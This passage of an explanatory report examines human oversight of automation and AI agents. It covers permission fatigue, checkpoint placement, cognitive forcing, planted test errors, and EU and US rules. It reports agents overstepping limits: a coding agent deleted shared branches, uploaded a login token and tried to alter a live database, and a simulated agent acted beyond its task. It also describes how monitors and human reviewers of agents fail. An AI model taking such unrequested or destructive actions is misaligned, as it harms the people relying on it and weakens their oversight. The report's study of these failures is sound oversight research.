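| **Mixed-initiative** | Some good results in short simulations; untested with very rare failures | Depends on who held the task and how much time is left | Untested |
| **Symbiotic teaming** | Untested over the long term | Untested over the long term | Untested |

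Mixed-initiative work might protect skills better than monitoring does, because the person still does part of the job, though they practise only that part. If an air traffic controller always gives level flights to the separation tool and handles the climbing ones herself, she may be out of practice with level flights when the tool hands them back. She could prevent this by rotating the work, but she would sometimes have to take tasks that the tool would do better.

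People may also take work back at the wrong time. Bainbridge cites a 1972 observation that operators let a computer assign most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. A design that relies on people to delegate more as their workload rises could therefore fail when it is most needed. The mixed-initiative experiments described earlier were too short to show how such habits develop over months.

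In symbiotic teaming, a tool that adapts to its user could make the loss of skill worse. If it learned that an air traffic controller was slow at rerouting flights around storms, it might start doing the rerouting for her. Her results would improve, but she would get less practice at the task she found hardest, and might be unable to do it if the tool failed in a storm. The tool could also learn to give her more practice in quiet weather, but only if its designers made keeping her skilled one of its goals.

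## How do people supervise AI agents that carry out long tasks?

AI agents are systems that use tools, such as a web browser or command line, to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software sometimes shows the wrong dose, and an engineer asks an agent built on a language model to fix it. The agent might read hundreds of files, rewrite a few, run tests, correct the live database of doses and restart the system. It chooses these steps as it goes, so the engineer cannot review them all in advance.

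Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, a 100-step task has a 37 per cent chance of containing no error, though agents do correct some of their own mistakes. Errors can also do immediate harm when an agent works on live systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes internal incidents in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal cluster, and tried to alter a database that live software was using.

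Agents also produce more than a person can easily read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that by January 2026, about one in 1,000 Claude Code turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A turn is the time Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The company also studied nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. Almost half were in software engineering, so most of the evidence on supervision comes from programmers. The riskier uses included deploying fixes to live web applications and retrieving patients' medical records.

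### Six ways to involve a person

The table applies the main designs to the hospital's software. Products often combine several of them.

| Design | In the hospital | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before each action | The engineer approves every command | Human-in-the-loop |
| Approval of a plan | She edits and accepts a list of steps | In the loop for the plan, at most on the loop for the work |
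| Pause at irreversible steps | The agent waits before changing the live doses | In the loop for those steps, at most on the loop for the rest |
| Questions from the agent | It asks which dose table is current | Deferral; mixed-initiative if she can also take over |
| Interruption by the user | She stops it and corrects a file herself | Human-on-the-loop; mixed-initiative if the agent can also hand work to her |
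| Review afterwards | She reads all the changes at the end | In the loop if nothing goes live without her approval; otherwise too late to stop the first error |

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines all of these except permission before each action. The prototype meets the stricter test for mixed initiative because the user can take over the agent's browser at any time and the agent can hand a step to the user. It can also save and reuse a plan that worked, but that falls well short of the long mutual adaptation that symbiotic teaming requires.

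### What happens to permission requests

People approve almost everything when an agent must ask permission before each action, even though this looks like the strictest form of control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97 per cent, up from 93 per cent in the company's earlier article. A high rate alone does not prove that people are careless, but it fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

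A test with planted errors gives better evidence of how well people supervise agents. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

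Stopping 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands reduces their number by a factor of only about 1.2. Safety engineers typically assume a factor of 10 for an operator answering an alarm. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live hospital database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, the engineer would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to reach a factor of 10.

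People may overestimate how carefully they check. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

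Many approval requests also give people little information to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in commercial products show a single line of raw computer code. Even an expert may learn little from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

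Showing people fewer requests may not be enough to prevent overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned task. Some participants ruled on every action. Others saw only the ten that a model had flagged, including all seven that overreached. A third group set four standing rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues, the standing rules blocked the least overreach, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. A rule about consequences, such as one that allows payments, cannot distinguish payments the task calls for from those it doesn't.

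### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with an agent, they in effect move from being in the loop, where they approve actions, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and intervene when needed. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

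Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. These users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments, or how many serious errors they missed. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

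Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. As with other forms of deferral, these questions do not protect against errors the agent makes confidently.

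### Does planning together help?

People seem to think harder about plans than about single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. Users probably rejected some plans because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, not because they had found errors, but the rejections show that users do not approve plans automatically.

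Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 research tasks that involved browsing websites and reading files. It completed 30.3 per cent of them alone and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user who could improve its plan and answer its questions. It asked that user for help during the work in only 10 per cent of tasks.

This result is weaker evidence about real people than it seems, because the "user" was another language model with a human-written plan for each task. This simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18 per cent of tasks where Magentic-UI gave none, which could account for much of the 21.6-point gain. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, an old model.

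Results were more mixed in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment in which 248 real people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. People could repair flawed plans and fix errors in execution, but they sometimes made good plans worse. Being involved also took more mental effort and did not help them judge when to trust the result, perhaps because wrong plans still looked plausible.

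Joint planning therefore makes most sense when the person knows something the agent does not. In a separate 12-person study of Magentic-UI, participants often edited plans to add their own preferences. The hospital's engineer might know that the agent must not restart the system at 2 a.m. because the night staff enter prescriptions then.

### Where to put the checks

Horvitz's rule for when to act and when to ask covers one decision at a time, but an agent's early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps of one minute each, with a 5 per cent chance of an error at each step. An error spoils all later steps until the engineer's next check. Each check takes her a minute, she notices every error, and the agent then redoes the spoiled steps correctly.

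| When she checks | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes of redone work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 20 | 1.0 | 21.0 |
| After every 5 steps | 4 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| After every 10 steps | 2 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Only at the end | 1 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

Checking a few times along the way takes less time than checking after every step or only at the end, and the exact number of checks matters little. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a fuller version of this calculation to place checks in shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. In an experiment with 48 people, these checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. They saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late.

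These calculations count only time and assume the agent can redo its work. If step 12 deletes patients' records, a check after step 15 comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An engineer supervising a coding agent must judge each of its steps while trying to finish her task. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests. She also does less programming herself, so she may lose the skills she needs to notice mistakes, as can happen to operators of older automation.

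They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users check even less.

The testers' falling refusal rate supports the claim about fatigue, but it covers a single session, so it can't show whether skills are lost over months. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but do not show that it has happened.

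They suggest that developers could have the engineer record her own view before she sees the agent's, group related changes into one review, and make the agent stop before consequential actions. Employers could plant known errors, schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them do some of the work without AI, and drop targets that reward approving a large volume of work. Tracking how quickly reviewers approve work might also reveal fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance.

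Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. Experienced users adapt, as their shift towards interrupting shows, but nobody has shown that the new habit catches more dangerous errors.

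### The case for fewer checks

Unnecessary checks leave less time for the ones that matter. If the engineer has an hour to supervise 300 actions, she can give each one 12 seconds. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, which would be two or three of the 300. If she approved only the plan and three such actions, she could spend 15 minutes on each.

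Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from fewer interruptions. But Mitchell and colleagues also treat expert attention as scarce, and propose limits within which an agent can act without approval. They are much less confident than Anthropic that people can stay alert between checks.

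Fewer checks are safer only if the agent stops in the right places. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible, and use another model to classify the uncertain cases. In a hospital, an action is reversible only if people can undo its consequences outside the computer. The engineer could restore an old dose table from a backup in a minute, but she could not take back a dose a nurse had already given.

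The request must also give the person enough information to judge the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make clear whether an action is reversible, and separate what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The hospital could let the agent work freely on a copy of the software. Before changing the live database, the agent would have to stop and list every drug whose dose would change. A pharmacist who can't read code could check that list.

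## Can design and training make human checks more reliable?

A list of changed doses lets a pharmacist check an AI agent's work, but she may still miss a wrong dose. Designers have tried to improve such checks by changing when people see the AI's answer and what they see with it. Employers can also limit caseloads, train staff and plant test cases. Several of these measures have worked in experiments, but few are supported by evidence from live service.

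### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. With AI, a common method is to have people record their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI then can't influence their first impression, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

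An influential early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), favoured the method. Online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised this ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. In some versions of the task, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time with one of these delays and 8 per cent of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately. But people who had no AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right.

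Doctors did not benefit in a more recent test. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests, but its advice was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen came from different recordings, as a further sign of a fault. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, while the other half saw the AI's answer first.

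The doctors' average accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Each case had only two possible answers and the AI was wrong in all of the last ten, so doctors got those right only by overriding it. Doctors who had answered first did so 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the others. The difference in how the two groups' results changed over the session was more than chance would easily explain, but the size of the final gap is uncertain. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against. The study therefore does not support cognitive forcing, but it provides only weak evidence that it does harm.

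Only six of the 48 doctors (12.5 per cent) mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5 per cent did when asked directly about changes. Among those who answered first, the first answers stayed about as accurate, but the doctors' confidence in them fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors questioned their own judgement instead of the system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) likewise conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

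The heart-sound study made the AI fail quickly, and in the same order for everyone. A real fault might be subtler and so harder to notice, though a doctor with a real patient would also have other information.

The meal and heart-sound experiments gave conflicting results on whether forcing helps, but in both, people with a faulty AI did worse than people without one. The doctors who answered first would have done better on the last 30 recordings if they had kept their original answers. A hospital might therefore gain more by sending disagreements to a second reader than by asking the same doctor to reconsider.

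Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the published version of the trial in which a chatbot compared its analysis with the doctor's. It reports that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps were 8.9 points higher among doctors who saw the AI's analysis first. That AI was usually right, so the trial does not show which order would be safer with a faulty one.

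### Explanations and confidence displays

Explaining an AI's answer often makes it more convincing without helping reviewers judge whether the reasoning holds up. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations, and *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people that suggest why. In those experiments, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

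Designers can therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps a person check the recommendation. If the air traffic controller's separation tool draws the projected paths of two aircraft, she can see at a glance whether a proposed descent keeps them apart. If it instead lists the ten factors that most influenced its recommendation, she has to work out for herself whether the aircraft would conflict before she can tell if those factors were the right ones. The National Academies note that transparency helps only once a person's attention is on the system, so even a good explanation doesn't help a controller who is looking elsewhere.

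The form of the advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants received advice from a biased AI when deciding whether to call the police. They followed its bias when the advice was an instruction, but not when it was only a flag for a risk of violence. Clinicians still used flags from an unbiased AI. This fits the laboratory finding that people cope worst with automation failures once the automation chooses the action as well as analysing the situation.

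Displaying the AI's confidence has had less success. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. The wording may matter. Vicente and Matute found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that emphasising an AI's errors instead of its accuracy made people less likely to adopt its biases. The doctors in the heart-sound study had read the AI's accuracy (96 per cent) rather than its error rate (one in 25 cases).

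*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a newer trial of a stronger signal, in which 72 doctors assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on how three other language models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. But unlike an AI's own confidence, the traffic light gave doctors an assessment from outside the system.

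### Giving the reviewer independent information

A second opinion helps most when it does not share the first one's mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best single system found 71, and all of them together found 93. Combining systems would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

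An AI meant to give an independent opinion can easily be influenced by the human's. In the chatbot trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case separately from the doctor. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 cases and found that the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3 per cent of the time when the AI had. The AI seems to have anchored on what the doctor had written, so its agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. A developer can prevent this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

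The most useful independent information often comes from a source other than the person or the AI. An air traffic controller can ask a pilot, and a power-grid engineer can run a simulation with a different weather forecast. In Sweden's ScreenTrustMRI trial, doctors ordered an MRI when an AI flagged a mammogram that radiologists had cleared. This is among the few remedies with randomised evidence from real patients.

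### Caseload, breaks and rotation

EU rules let airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a ten-minute break or switch to another task, according to CASRA (2023), a Swiss centre for security research. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) describes this limit as a precaution without clear evidence behind it. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* reports that security officers maintained their performance during an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks.

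Live screening seems harder. CASRA (2018) cites a study of working screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, by 2 per cent at first and then faster. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study, after which CASRA concluded that screening for 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if officers can stop when their concentration fades. This suggests that people who review AI outputs should have a shorter time limit on busy days and be free to stop early without penalty.

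A caseload limit also needs a rule for handling cases beyond it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that staff at Anthropic review only about 50 records of AI agents' activity a week. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts, clearing them at that pace would take almost two years. Reviewers would presumably speed up, but each check would then be less thorough. A hospital could decide in advance to pause its AI tool, or call in more staff, once the queue passes a certain length.

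### Practice without the AI, and practice with its failures

A reviewer who never does the job herself may lose the skill to notice mistakes, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. The National Academies cite experiments in which periods of manual work, a form of adaptive automation, kept operators more engaged and helped them retain skills. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that doctors might also preserve their skill by answering before they see the AI's view, since they then practise on every case, though each case takes longer.

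In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, although the training did not fully solve the problem of too little checking. General training in AI may not be enough. All the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had been trained to use AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

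A useful simulator session for an air traffic controller might run smoothly for two hours before the separation tool misjudges one aircraft's climb. If failures came every ten minutes, she would learn to expect them, although they are rare at work. The session should also reproduce the other alarms that a fault would set off. Boeing left these out when it tested how pilots would respond to MCAS.

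The best field evidence on training comes from Penda's Kenyan clinics, where coaching and individual feedback helped halve the share of visits that ended with a serious alert unresolved. But this coaching taught clinicians to take the AI's warnings seriously, and nobody has shown that similar coaching would help them catch the AI's mistakes.

### Planted test cases

Airports have been planting test cases the longest. Their software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system shows her at once whether the item was a test. If it was, she inspects the X-ray again with the image removed. This gives her practice and feedback, and lets the airport measure how much she detects.

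It also aims to counter screeners' tendency to miss more weapons when weapons are rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that rarity makes screeners less inclined to raise an alarm. Showing targets more often should therefore raise the detection rate, but it would probably also raise the number of false alarms. At an airport, a false alarm usually means a bag search and a few minutes' delay. In a hospital, a reviewer who became more willing to object might change more of the AI's correct results to wrong ones.

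Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent better odds of passing a covert test, so the planted images do measure some of the skill needed to find real items. But screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images.

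The planted images are easier to detect partly because some look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34 per cent of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. Detection of planted images rose over the four years of the larger study, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. The study is therefore good evidence that planting images measures detection, but not that the practice improves detection.

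Some other fields also use planted test cases. Pistillo and colleagues report that US clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the examiner knows, alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions. They propose that AI companies do the same by planting flaws, such as a hidden security hole in AI-written code, and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Anthropic has tested paid coders with dangerous commands, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the staff who review what AI companies' own monitors flag.

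Planted errors are harder to use in AI review than in baggage screening. Guns look much the same from bag to bag, but a new AI model may make new kinds of mistake, so the test cases would need regular replacement. They should also include omissions. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions from the papers. The organisation must also make sure it removes every planted error afterwards. If a hospital plants a wrong dose and the pharmacist approves it, the software has to block the prescription before it reaches a nurse.

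### Which remedies have field evidence?

| Remedy | Laboratory or simulator | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging first** | Mixed: helped with meals, not with heart sounds | PRAIM showed its alerts after the first reading, but did not test the delay separately |
| **Explanations and confidence** | Help when checking is easier than doing the task; ratings from other models raised scores | Little or none |
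| **Independent information** | Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten of Berger's datasets | Randomised trial of extra MRI scans |
| **Caseload limits and breaks** | No decline over an hour of simulated screening | Detection fell within minutes under high workload |
| **Practice without the AI** | Better engagement and skill retention | Loss of skill is possible, but the remedy is untested |
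| **Training with AI failures** | More thorough checking | Little or none |
| **Planted test cases** | Show large differences in how much people catch | Predict detection of real items; no proof that they raise it |

### Measuring a check in service

Most of these remedies are unproven in live work, so an organisation that adopts one needs to measure whether it helps. The main measures are the catch rate, the wrongful override rate, the time per case and performance after a silent fault. The first two, combined with the AI's own error rate, show whether review reduces errors at all.

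Planted errors give the catch rate. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of them and the organisation wants to know this share to within a margin *m*, with 95 per cent confidence, it needs about

*n* = 3.84 × *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*²

If a reviewer catches about 70 per cent of errors, measuring her catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes 81 planted errors, and measuring it to within 5 points takes 323. If she reviews 200 outputs a shift and 2 per cent of them contain planted errors, she will see 81 in about 20 shifts. With real errors at a rate of one in 1,000 outputs, she would need about 400 shifts to see 81, and nobody would know about most of those she missed.

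Reviewers need to be tested on more planted cases when the result has consequences for them. At the European airport, an average of 125 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication, but they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images, before an airport sends someone for compulsory retraining.

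Safety engineers usually credit an operator with stopping at most nine in ten errors. Before crediting a reviewer with that rate, an organisation could require her to catch 29 planted errors in a row. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 90 per cent or less would have under a 5 per cent chance of passing. But a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of errors would pass only 23 per cent of the time, so a fairer test would use more planted errors and allow a few misses.

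Planted errors do not reveal wrongful overrides, because those happen when the AI was right. An airport screener who rejected every bag would get a perfect score on planted images. A panel can find wrongful overrides by examining the outputs that the reviewer changed. If she spoils 1 per cent of correct results, a sample of 1,500 correct outputs would be enough to estimate this rate to within about half a percentage point. The panel would examine only her changes, about 15 of them wrongful, rather than all 1,500 outputs. Airports generally lack a wrongful override rate for individual screeners.

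Time per case should include the time until someone fixes the problem. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the delays from the AI's action to an alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, which a measure of reviewer response time alone would have missed.

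Averages can also hide a decline during the day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the AI less often as she tires, and whether she still asks for more information when the stakes are high. If she misses planted errors, her employer could give her a break, a different task or retraining. The paper warns that people may try to improve these figures instead of the checks themselves.

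An organisation can test whether people notice silent faults, which set off no alarm, by using a simulator. It makes the tool gradually worse, as in the heart-sound study, and counts the cases that pass before anyone reports a problem. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for the results: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. The doctors in their study met neither standard for the whole study.

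Individual reviewers will struggle to notice a silent fault because each sees too few cases. Suppose radiologists normally disagree with a tool on 3 per cent of scans, and a fault raises this to 5 per cent. For a radiologist who reads 100 scans a day, disagreements would rise from about three to five, which often happens by chance. Across a hospital with 1,200 scans a day, they would rise from about 36 to 60, an increase of about four times the usual day-to-day variation. The hospital could also run a fixed set of scans with known answers through the tool every morning. This would reveal a fault in the software before it affected that day's patients, but not a problem caused by a new scanner or a change in who comes for screening.

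## What do the rules require, and how can an organisation choose a model?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but it doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. US rules on medical software and weapons take different approaches. An organisation has to follow whichever rules apply and still work out where a person would reduce errors.

### What Article 14 requires

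The Act's high-risk systems include AI that helps keep electricity and water supplies safe, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

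As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

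The words "safe state" matter in high-reliability work because a stop button that simply switched off the air traffic controller's separation tool could leave her with converging aircraft that she had not been following. The clause on automation bias is weaker, because the trial by Qazi and colleagues of doctors trained in AI suggests that awareness of the bias does not prevent it.

Article 14 does not prescribe any of the three models. Baum and Laux interpret it as requiring a person on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene effectively. They contrast it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. A company could therefore have a person approve every decision and still fall short of Article 14 if that person cannot understand the system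 well enough to know when it is wrong.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are among the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

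The second check catches fewer errors if both people find the same cases hard, as with two readings of an X-ray. If the first person accepts 30 per cent of false matches, and the second accepts 60 per cent of those because the faces look alike, 18 per cent get through.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

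### Medical software and weapons in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of Article 14 for medical devices, but it uses human review as one test of which software needs regulation. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software, and if it meets other conditions. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but the independent review condition is in the law itself.

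The FDA can also authorise a device that works without a human check. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. In a study of 900 patients, the AI correctly identified 87 per cent of those with the disease and 90 per cent of those without it. The developer had to provide evidence of the device's own accuracy, but Article 14 would also require the developer to design the device so that people could oversee it.

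The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is a Pentagon directive last known to have been revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but some defensive systems are exempt. For example, a ship's crew may supervise a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because they could arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

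In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if it became policy, "involved" could describe someone who approves each strike or someone who set the limits a week earlier. The EU's AI Act does not resolve this ambiguity, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

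### Can a duty to oversee AI do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility because they can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

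The first step of this argument has a good deal of support. For example, the coders in Anthropic's test refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The Uber crash in Tempe shows how blame can shift. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors had found no basis for charging the company, which had switched off the car's emergency braking.

Supporters of oversight duties can reply that someone has to be responsible for a system's decisions, and that a duty to make oversight possible forces companies to design better systems. Article 14 supports this reply better than a rule that only requires a person to be present, because a provider fails in its duty if overseers cannot understand or stop its high-risk system, however hard they try. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

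This reply depends on someone testing whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily do this. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course on automation bias, but neither fact shows that staff would notice a wrong answer. Testing whether they catch planted errors would give better evidence. Guidance is starting to appear. For example, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, works through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

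Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green wrote about government algorithms, but requiring evidence beforehand suits high-reliability organisations especially well, because they cannot wait for accidents to show that a check has failed. Some already do part of this by testing their staff in simulators.

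### Utah's staged acne pilot

Utah is testing a way to loosen human oversight as evidence builds. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and clinicians handle anything else, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

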